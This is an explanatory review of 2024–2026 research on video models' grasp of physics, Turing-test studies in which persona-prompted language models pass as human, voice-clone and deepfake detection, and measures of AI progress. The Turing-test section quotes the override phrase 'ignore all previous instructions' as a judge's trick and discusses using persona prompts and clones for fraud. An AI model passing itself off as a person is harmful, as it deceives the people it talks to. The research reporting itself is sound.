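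Supporters of the claim argue that a model can't predict how a video continues unless it has learned that dropped things fall and juice colours water. Language models learned grammar by predicting text, so video models might learn mechanics by predicting video. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on video can't test what causes what, as a child does by pushing a toy off a table, and that it can often predict well by reproducing common patterns. LeCun, one of the sceptics, called predicting the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder.

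### Testing simple laws of motion

Kang, Yue and colleagues tested the claim in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using simulations in which the correct motion was known exactly. They trained video diffusion models only on simulated videos of coloured balls rolling at a steady speed, colliding or falling in a curve. Each model saw the first three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to generate the rest. Software then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

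The models did almost perfectly when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range used in training. For steady motion, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on three million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the real simulation measured the same way. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not fix this. A medium-sized model had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos, respectively.

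The way the models failed suggests that they were imitating the closest training example. One model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow ball. When the team added mirror-image training videos, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed in mid-course. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a red ball, and in 1,400 tests of this kind it always kept the colour rather than the shape.

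The models did much better at combining things they had seen separately. The team used a simulator with eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and put four types in each scene, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten for testing. Human judges found that 67% of the test videos looked physically wrong when a model had trained on six combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The rate was 24% for a smaller model trained on the same 60, so size helped here as well. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

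Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a model to discover physical laws. Their evidence supports this for small models with narrow training. Their largest model had 456 million parameters, compared with 14 billion for Wan. Commercial models also learn from enormous collections of real footage, which include both slow and fast balls. When the team trained models on very slow and very fast balls, the models handled the speeds in between badly if the gap was wide and mostly well if it was narrow. A model with broad training data could therefore get the physics right in everyday scenes but still get it wrong in unusual ones.

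### Predicting what real objects do next

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested video models with real footage of 66 experiments on solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row. In another, either a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. They gave each model the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds if it could not take video, and had it generate the next five. They also gave most models a description that did not reveal the outcome.

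The test, called Physics-IQ, measures whether movement happens in the right place, at the right time and in the right amount, and how closely the pixels match. It scores place by dividing the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. The two real takes of an experiment averaged 0.68 on this measure, because even real dominoes don't fall exactly the same way twice. The overall score is scaled so that the match between two real takes equals 100.

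The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, and Sora came last with 10.0. Some clips were good, such as VideoPoet's of paint smearing across glass. In others, each frame looked real but the sequence was impossible. In Runway's clip of someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appeared and the match lit it.

The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal model, to pick out the generated clip from pairs of real and generated ones. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time with Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86.9% of the time with one version of Google's Lumiere. So Sora made the most realistic-looking clips despite having the lowest physics score. Across all eight systems, the researchers found no statistically significant link between realism and physics, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

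Sora's score probably understates how much physics it had learned. It often cut to another camera angle although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and after a cut most of the picture counts as moving. The researchers expected its score to rise substantially if it kept the camera fixed. VideoPoet had an advantage because it was given three seconds of video, and it scored 20.3 when given only a single frame. The test did not include Veo 2, which was not yet generally available.

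Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and judged the prompt unclear for 69 of its 198 videos. One prompt described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, so a model could reasonably show it stopping short. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the experiment affected the score. When the team corrected these faults and changed the scoring, the ranking of six newer models shifted, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts, largely because it moved the camera less. The original study's finding of a large gap between generated and real videos is therefore more trustworthy than its ranking of the models.

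Motamed and colleagues did not think their results ruled out OpenAI's claim, and they expected larger and more varied training sets to help. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists as an open question whether watching video is enough or a model has to interact with the world.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

In September 2025, another team at Google DeepMind made a more optimistic case in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). Computer vision had long relied on a separate system for each job, such as finding edges or separating objects from the background. The team asked whether one video model could do many of these jobs "zero-shot", meaning from instructions alone with no extra training for the task, much as GPT-3 had begun to do for language.

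The team gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video. To test whether it could solve a maze, for example, they gave it a picture of a maze with a red circle at the start and an instruction to slide the circle along the white path to the green goal. They compare the video's frames to the written steps of a reasoning model, because each frame can bring the solution a little closer.

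"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" analysed 18,384 videos. The researchers ran Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 tasks and judged themselves whether each video solved the task. The tasks included sharpening a blurred photo, showing which objects float, rolling a burrito and removing objects from a pile in an order that would not make it collapse. The researchers took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

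The other seven tasks had numerical scores. The table shows four of them, all with the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the edges in a photo | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised system |
| Colour each object separately | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Line up all the animals in a picture | Up to 93% | Veo 2 did about as well as chance |
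| Solve a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 3 also did much better than Veo 2 at completing symmetrical patterns. In a test of visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size to a new object. When the change was a rotation or reflection, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so it was consistently making the same kind of mistake. When editing photos, Veo 3 kept details and textures well but sometimes moved the camera or animated people without being asked.

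The maze result is the clearest sign of progress, because software checked whether the circle had crossed a wall. Veo 2, announced only five months before Veo 3, often broke the rules within the first few frames. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes, but that figure counts every maze it solved at least once in ten attempts. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, Veo 3 would need a success rate of about 14% per attempt to reach that figure, and Veo 2 would need about 1.5% to reach its own. Real mazes differ in difficulty, so the true single-attempt rates were probably higher.

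Taking the best of ten attempts inflates scores more on some tasks than others. The pictures in the animal task showed one to nine animals, and the score depended on getting the number right. A system that guessed the number at random would be right at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time, which makes the 93% score less impressive. The score for colouring objects also uses the best frame anywhere in the video, and a user would have to know which frame that was.

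A language model rewrote the prompts before Veo received them, so the language model may have done some of the reasoning. The team thinks it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. In the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have simply supplied those answers, although it might still have given useful hints.

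Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the symmetry task, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 points for random patterns on the first attempt. Asking Veo 3 to put objects on a green background worked better than asking for a white one, perhaps because its training data included many videos with green screens. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better prompt might always exist. That is a fair point about ability, but ordinary users will often write worse prompts than the researchers did. Google also had an interest in the result because it developed the model it was testing.

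### An independent check with stricter scoring

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan 2.2 on 1,853 problems, including mazes, Sudoku, school and competition mathematics, finding a route through a building, and everyday physics. No one on the team was from Google or OpenAI. Each model made five videos per problem, and a video counted as a success only if it met every requirement. In a maze, for instance, the path had to reach the goal without crossing a wall, and the maze had to stay unchanged.

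| Task | Veo 3 | Sora 2 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Basic physical interactions | 41.7% | 76.0% | 26.7% |
| Sports scenes | 60.0% | 64.0% | 21.3% |

Veo 3's maze scores of 3.7% in MMGR and 78% in DeepMind's study measure different things. The MMGR figure is a success rate per attempt, corresponding to 44 successes in 1,200 videos, and covers mazes of three difficulty levels. Cai and colleagues also used standard prompts without tuning them for each model. Their figure should be compared with DeepMind's single-attempt rate, which could be as low as 14%. Harder mazes and less suitable prompts could explain much of the remaining gap.

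The exact success rate of 3.7% is uncertain too. When people checked a sample of Veo 3's mazes, they disagreed with the scoring software 4.4% of the time, which is more than the success rate itself. Even if the software had missed a success in every one of those cases, the rate would be only about 8%.

In these failures, Veo 3 changed the problem or broke its rules. It altered the given numbers in a Sudoku, drew paths through walls and, in one navigation task, added a second traveller. A single altered digit makes a Sudoku solution wrong, though the video may look smooth. Gemini 3 Pro, working in text, solved 64% of the same type of puzzle and 59% of the mazes, so the problems were not beyond AI.

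Video models did best on everyday physics, where their training videos offer the most examples. But those scores come from only 50 prompts, and the clips were judged by an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose judgments matched people's on 65% of the Veo 3 physics videos that people checked. Gemini also judged only whether a clip looked physically plausible, while Physics-IQ compares a clip with what really happened. Sora 2's 76% therefore does not show that it overcame the weakness seen in the original Sora on that test.

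In the navigation tasks, image generators scored much higher than video models, but at least one of those scores is unreliable. Nano Banana Pro scored 85% at finding routes through three-dimensional views of buildings, compared with 22.5% for Veo 3, but people agreed with the AI judge on only 22% of the Nano Banana Pro results they checked for that task.

These weaknesses matter a good deal for a robot that plans its movements with a video model, because adding a door that isn't there could ruin the plan. They matter much less for fraud, because a fake clip of a company director asking for a payment only needs a believable face and voice for a few seconds.

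## 2025 and 2026: People mistake models for other people

Unlike a fake clip, an impostor in a live conversation has to respond to whatever the other person says. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines this way in 1950. In 2025 a language model passed a five-minute version of the test in typed chat, although it needed detailed instructions on what sort of person to imitate. People also struggle to tell the best generated voices, faces and videos from real ones, but their accuracy varies widely between studies.

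### Turing's game and an easier version

In Turing's game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both claim to be the human. The judge then has to say which is the person. If judges can't do this reliably, the machine passes.

Many experimenters use a simpler game, in which the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. This is easier for the machine, because the judge can only compare the witness's replies with a general idea of how people chat, and can't ask a second witness the same question and compare the answers. A trusting judge can also call every witness human, which isn't possible in the three-party game because the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine.

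Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, started with the two-party game, which they ran on a public website for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). With their best prompt, GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. They then ran a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants and a five-minute limit. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and real people 67%. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time.

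Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's 54% as a pass because judges did no better than chance at spotting it. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, the philosopher Marco Giunti (2025) defended such experiments against a critic who denied that anyone had run a serious test, but he preferred a stricter standard, that a machine should pass for human as often as people do. GPT-4 fell 13 points short of that standard. The published version of Jones and Bergen's study, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a group of students, who took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time.

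At a rough estimate, GPT-4 would have seemed more human than the real person in about 40% of three-party games. This estimate is based on the rates at which judges answered "human", 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. It assumes that how human a witness seems varies from chat to chat along a bell curve, and that judges answer "human" whenever the impression is strong enough.

### The three-party experiment

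Jones and Bergen (2026) made such direct comparisons with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The journal PNAS published the study on 19 May 2026, but the pair had already released the main results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes to question both witnesses. The software delayed each machine's reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. A typical conversation had only eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

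The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, ELIZA and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In some games, the language models received only an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In others, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

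| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat a real person in almost three games out of four. Careless judging can't explain this, because random guessing pulls the result towards 50%. Guessing could explain part of Llama's 56%, but the judges were paying enough attention to reject ELIZA 77% of the time. Some judges who picked ELIZA as the human had a reason, such as thinking an AI would not be so rude.

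Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so some people have treated fooling judges 30% of the time as a pass. That is a very low bar, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen used 50% instead.

A rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5 and the people were distinguishable, because the judges would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed all their answers. The judges were comparing each witness with their own idea of a person, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than the people did. Jones and Bergen point out that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play a slangy 19-year-old.

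### How much the instructions contributed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate by 42 points among students and 33 points among Prolific participants. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) count 187 words in the persona instructions and 21 in the bare instructions. Both versions also came with background such as the rules of the game and recent news.

Changing the model made less difference. With the bare instruction, GPT-4.5 did about 15 points better than GPT-4o and about as well as Llama. Neither OpenAI model did significantly better than ELIZA. Anyone who tested them only this way would have concluded that chatbots had barely improved at passing for human since the 1960s.

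A model needs good instructions, but it also has to play the part convincingly for a whole conversation. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time and Llama 56%, which is a difference in ability. But some apparent progress may come from better prompts. In the two-party game, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 20% in the 2023 study to 50% in the 2024 study, where it had a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. The participants and the exact version of GPT-3.5 had also changed, so the prompt may not explain the whole increase.

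Testing GPT-4o with a persona in the three-party game would help to separate the two effects. It played that game only with the bare instruction and received just 21% of the votes. In the two-party game it had reached 77% with a persona, so it might have done far better here with one.

In their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen called the question of whether the model or the prompt deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from instructions people wrote, and that developers could train the persona into a model. The 2026 version keeps these arguments but treats the models' failure without a persona as a real finding. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

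For fraud, the 73% figure is the relevant one, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt in a few minutes. The 36% figure is a better measure of how well a model would pass for human without being told how.

### Whether five minutes is long enough

To answer the objection that four messages to each witness were too few, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations, which typically ran to 22 messages. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models had the persona prompt and passed the test.

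The extra time may still have helped the judges. Among Prolific participants, Llama's and ELIZA's rates each fell by about ten points, from 65% and 27% in the five-minute games. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are in the direction critics would expect. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had, though both the model and the time limit had changed.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and their judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They also ran the comparison Turing described in 1950, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the judge has to tell him from a real woman. Judges were right in only 16 of the 37 games with the man. On their reading of Turing, a machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

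Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that models passed, but their own data offer little support for this. Only four of their games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. The judges made only one mistake in 37 games against the machine, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of time.

The model and its prompt are at least as likely to explain the result. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5 and was prompted to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of GPT-4.5's slangy persona. A better test of the objection would give a recent model a good persona and an unlimited conversation, which neither team did.

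### Whether better judges would catch the machine

The judges were ordinary people with no training and no stated reward for being right. This roughly follows Turing, who said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines. But a bank that wants to know whether its fraud team would notice a chatbot needs results from trained people.

It is unclear how much knowing about AI would help people spot it. In the 2023 website test, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would be right.

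The judges' technique may matter more. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the model's prompt. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so teaching everyone these tricks might not make them as accurate. Questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful, perhaps because models' training data includes so much about them.

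Students were better than Prolific participants at telling each machine from a human. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from knowing the same campus slang and lunch spots as the human witness. Even so, most students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student.

### Imitation and intelligence

Turing expected judges to ask about things like chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of games in the three-party experiments included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Judges most often based their explanations on a witness's writing style, such as a typo. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. A model can therefore fail the test by answering too well, which makes the test a strange measure of intelligence.

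Jones and Bergen largely accept this. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and that its results should be weighed alongside other evidence about intelligence. They don't accept that the models won by tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than the real person in the other window, who could also make typos and use slang.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that six common criticisms of the test are unfair to Turing, including the complaint that it encourages people to build machines that deceive. It traces them largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and gave the test an influential new interpretation. This may answer the criticisms of Turing's 1950 paper, but the judges in 2025 mostly made small talk, so their verdicts are good evidence about direct risks such as impersonation but weak evidence about indirect ones such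 as hacking.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning lets impostors use the telephone as well as text. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States using a commercial service from ElevenLabs, which needed recordings of only two short answers from each speaker.

In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them real voices and half AI clones, and said whether each was real or generated. They recognised 61% of the clones but also called 33% of the real voices AI-generated. They did better on longer clips. In another experiment, 304 listeners who had not been told that some voices might be artificial heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They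 rarely said this about two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same person" by default.

A fake voice can therefore pass as a particular person even when someone listening for fakes might catch it. Someone who answers the phone and hears a familiar voice is in the same position as the second group.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found clones even harder to detect. They used 40 real voices and 50 listeners per experiment. In one, listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a later experiment that mixed all the kinds of voice, the figures were 70% and 72%. Generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone, were much easier to spot.

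The method probably explains part of the difference from Barrington and colleagues' results. Lavan and colleagues gave the software more speech to copy, about four minutes for each clone. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both real and generated recordings, so listeners lost some of the clues that a voice was real. A clean recording of one sentence is a good test of the cloning software, but a phone call is longer and contains more hesitation and noise.

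Lavan and colleagues also found that convincing fakes made listeners doubt real voices. Listeners who heard real recordings alongside generic AI voices called 81% of the real ones human. A different group, who heard the same recordings alongside voice clones, called only 62% of them human.

### Faces and video

According to Barrington and colleagues, earlier studies found that people do no better than chance at telling AI-generated still portraits from real ones. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* extends this finding to celebrities, using pictures made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. The researchers suspect that the software does best with the most famous people, because its training data probably contain more pictures of them. They barred participants from using mobile phones, so the pictures were larger than many people would see in a news feed.

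In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition skills were better at spotting generated faces than 381 people with typical ability. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older method than diffusion, so the advantage may not carry over to newer pictures.

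The table extends the earlier Veo 3 comparison to other video and to voices. It shows how often people judged generated clips to be AI and how often they judged real clips to be AI.

| Study and material | Participants | Generated clips called AI | Real clips called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voice clones | 300 | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, voice clones | 50 | 42% | 38% |
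| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 50 | 59% | 19% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 video | 87 | 43% | 36% |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis video from all generators | 20 | 60% | 23% |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis video from Seedance 2.0 | 20 | 41% | 23% |

The reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues were better at telling real footage from AI clips than the viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, because they were less suspicious of real footage. The third column alone doesn't show this difference, and the Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0 clips look about equally convincing there. The comparison isn't exact, since Liang and colleagues also let people answer "uncertain" and had only 20 reviewers.

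Weaker fakes are much easier to catch. The viewers who struggled with Veo 3 recognised 79% of the clips that another model had made from a still image. *FakeParts* (2025) tested 80 people on a mixture of real videos and ones that AI had altered or generated. They were right 75% of the time, which was better than any automatic detector in the study. They easily noticed a change in the style of the whole picture but had trouble spotting a small region that AI had filled in. An average over such a mixture is a poor guide to how well people would spot fakes made with the best available tool.

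People may also misjudge their own skill at spotting AI video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, reports a link between overconfidence in this skill and willingness to share videos. The link doesn't show that overconfidence causes the sharing.

### Talking to a machine in real time

The voice and video studies used recordings and the Turing tests used typed messages, so none of them tested a live phone call. A convincing call has to combine a natural voice with quick replies.

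The first version of ChatGPT's voice mode used three programs in sequence. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read it aloud. OpenAI measured an average wait of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The language model received only the words, so it couldn't detect an angry or joking tone.

Real-time speech models take in and produce sound directly. OpenAI announced one, GPT-4o, in May 2024 and reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds, close to that of a person in conversation. Users could interrupt it, and it could laugh or change its tone. A five-second silence after every question would make most callers suspicious, so the shorter delay removed an obvious sign that the speaker was a machine. However, the response time is OpenAI's own figure and measures only speed, so it doesn't show that anyone mistook the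 voice for a person.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) examined that question with a Turing test for spoken dialogue. Human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly overall, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. In the two-party text game, judges had recognised GPT-4 as a machine only 46% of the time. The two studies used different models and methods, but the large difference suggests that machines were still easier to recognise in speech than in typed chat. Speech models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

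Nine AI models judged the same dialogues much less accurately than people did. They averaged 45%, worse than guessing, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several, including an audio version of GPT-4o, labelled most of the dialogues as human, so a phone company using them to screen calls would have let most of the machines through.

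## 2024 to 2026: Evidence that progress has accelerated

The two best-known scales for measuring AI progress without a maximum score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, both show that AI has improved faster since 2024, mostly in mathematics and programming. Researchers use such scales to measure the rate of improvement because most exams saturate within two or three years, and a Turing test can show only whether a model has reached a certain level.

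### How an index combines many tests

The ECI builds on the formula that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, and adds a second number for each question:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

When the model's ability, θ, equals the question's difficulty, b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A badly worded question that strong models miss almost as often as weak ones has low discrimination.

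The index treats a whole benchmark like one question, so P becomes the share of the benchmark that a model gets right. Software fits all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together so that the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. The index can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models have benchmarks in common with both. It can therefore compare GPT-3.5 with a model from 2026, even though few benchmarks suit both.

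The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a(θ − b) is 0.1 × (130 − 140), or −1, so its predicted score is σ(−1), or 27%. The table adds a second benchmark with the same difficulty but higher discrimination.

| Model | ECI score | Predicted result, a = 0.1 | Predicted result, a = 0.3 |
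|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 73% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 89% | 99.8% |

The second benchmark clearly separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 but is nearly useless for comparing GPT-5 with Claude Fable 5, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. As with Elo ratings, a score of 161 does not mean a model is 7% better than one that scores 150.

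### A faster trend from April 2024

Epoch AI collected scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, and the best fit had them meet on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would have taken almost two and a half years, but it took less than 14 months.

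The size and date of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the later rate was usually between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the date of the change ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, and it warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after that whole range of dates. The two fitted lines had to meet, so a sudden jump in September would have put the bend some months earlier, where the steeper line, extended backwards from its higher starting level, crosses the old one.

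The top score barely rose in the year just before the bend, which makes the acceleration look larger. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored less than one point above GPT-4. Between GPT-4's release and Gemini 3 Pro's in November 2025, the top score rose by about 10.5 points a year, which is faster than the 8.3 before the bend but well below the 15.5 after it.

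### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test, from April 2026. It uses four measures of ability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of the time horizon, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line
- an index of mathematical ability, which applies the formula above to individual questions from contests and other tests
- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

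Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the software sets the other values.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = A + Bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at their own speed |
| Bent line | A line that may bend once | Speed changes at one date, if at all |
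| Log-augmented line | y = A + t(B + C ln t) | Speeds up, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = A + Bt + Ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = A + B(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = A + Be^(Ct) | Speed grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = A + B/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

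A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones, then added the next score and repeated the test. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, with extra weight on large errors.

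Developers now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. So Epoch AI selected and spaced the data in four ways, including one that spread each gain evenly over the days between two record-setting releases. The main conclusions stayed the same. Epoch AI also removed individual data points, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

Progress sped up on three measures, the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so the data do not show how fast progress is speeding up. Companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, and the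 study cannot separate these causes.

The best-fitting curve also benefits from hindsight. It relies on a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody could have drawn in June 2024 because no such models had been released. The split is therefore more useful for explaining the speed-up than it would have been for predicting it.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

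Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and software can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. The three measures also overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. The study does not show that image reasoning or video generation sped up. Existing scores can't show whether they did, because MMMU-Pro is close to saturation and video ratings have no fixed scale.

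### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

P(success) = σ(a(ln H − ln t))

This is the ECI formula, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of t, the time a human needs for the task. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a slope, a, of about 0.8. With that slope, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

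METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This changed the estimates for models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Release | First set of tasks | Larger set |
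|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

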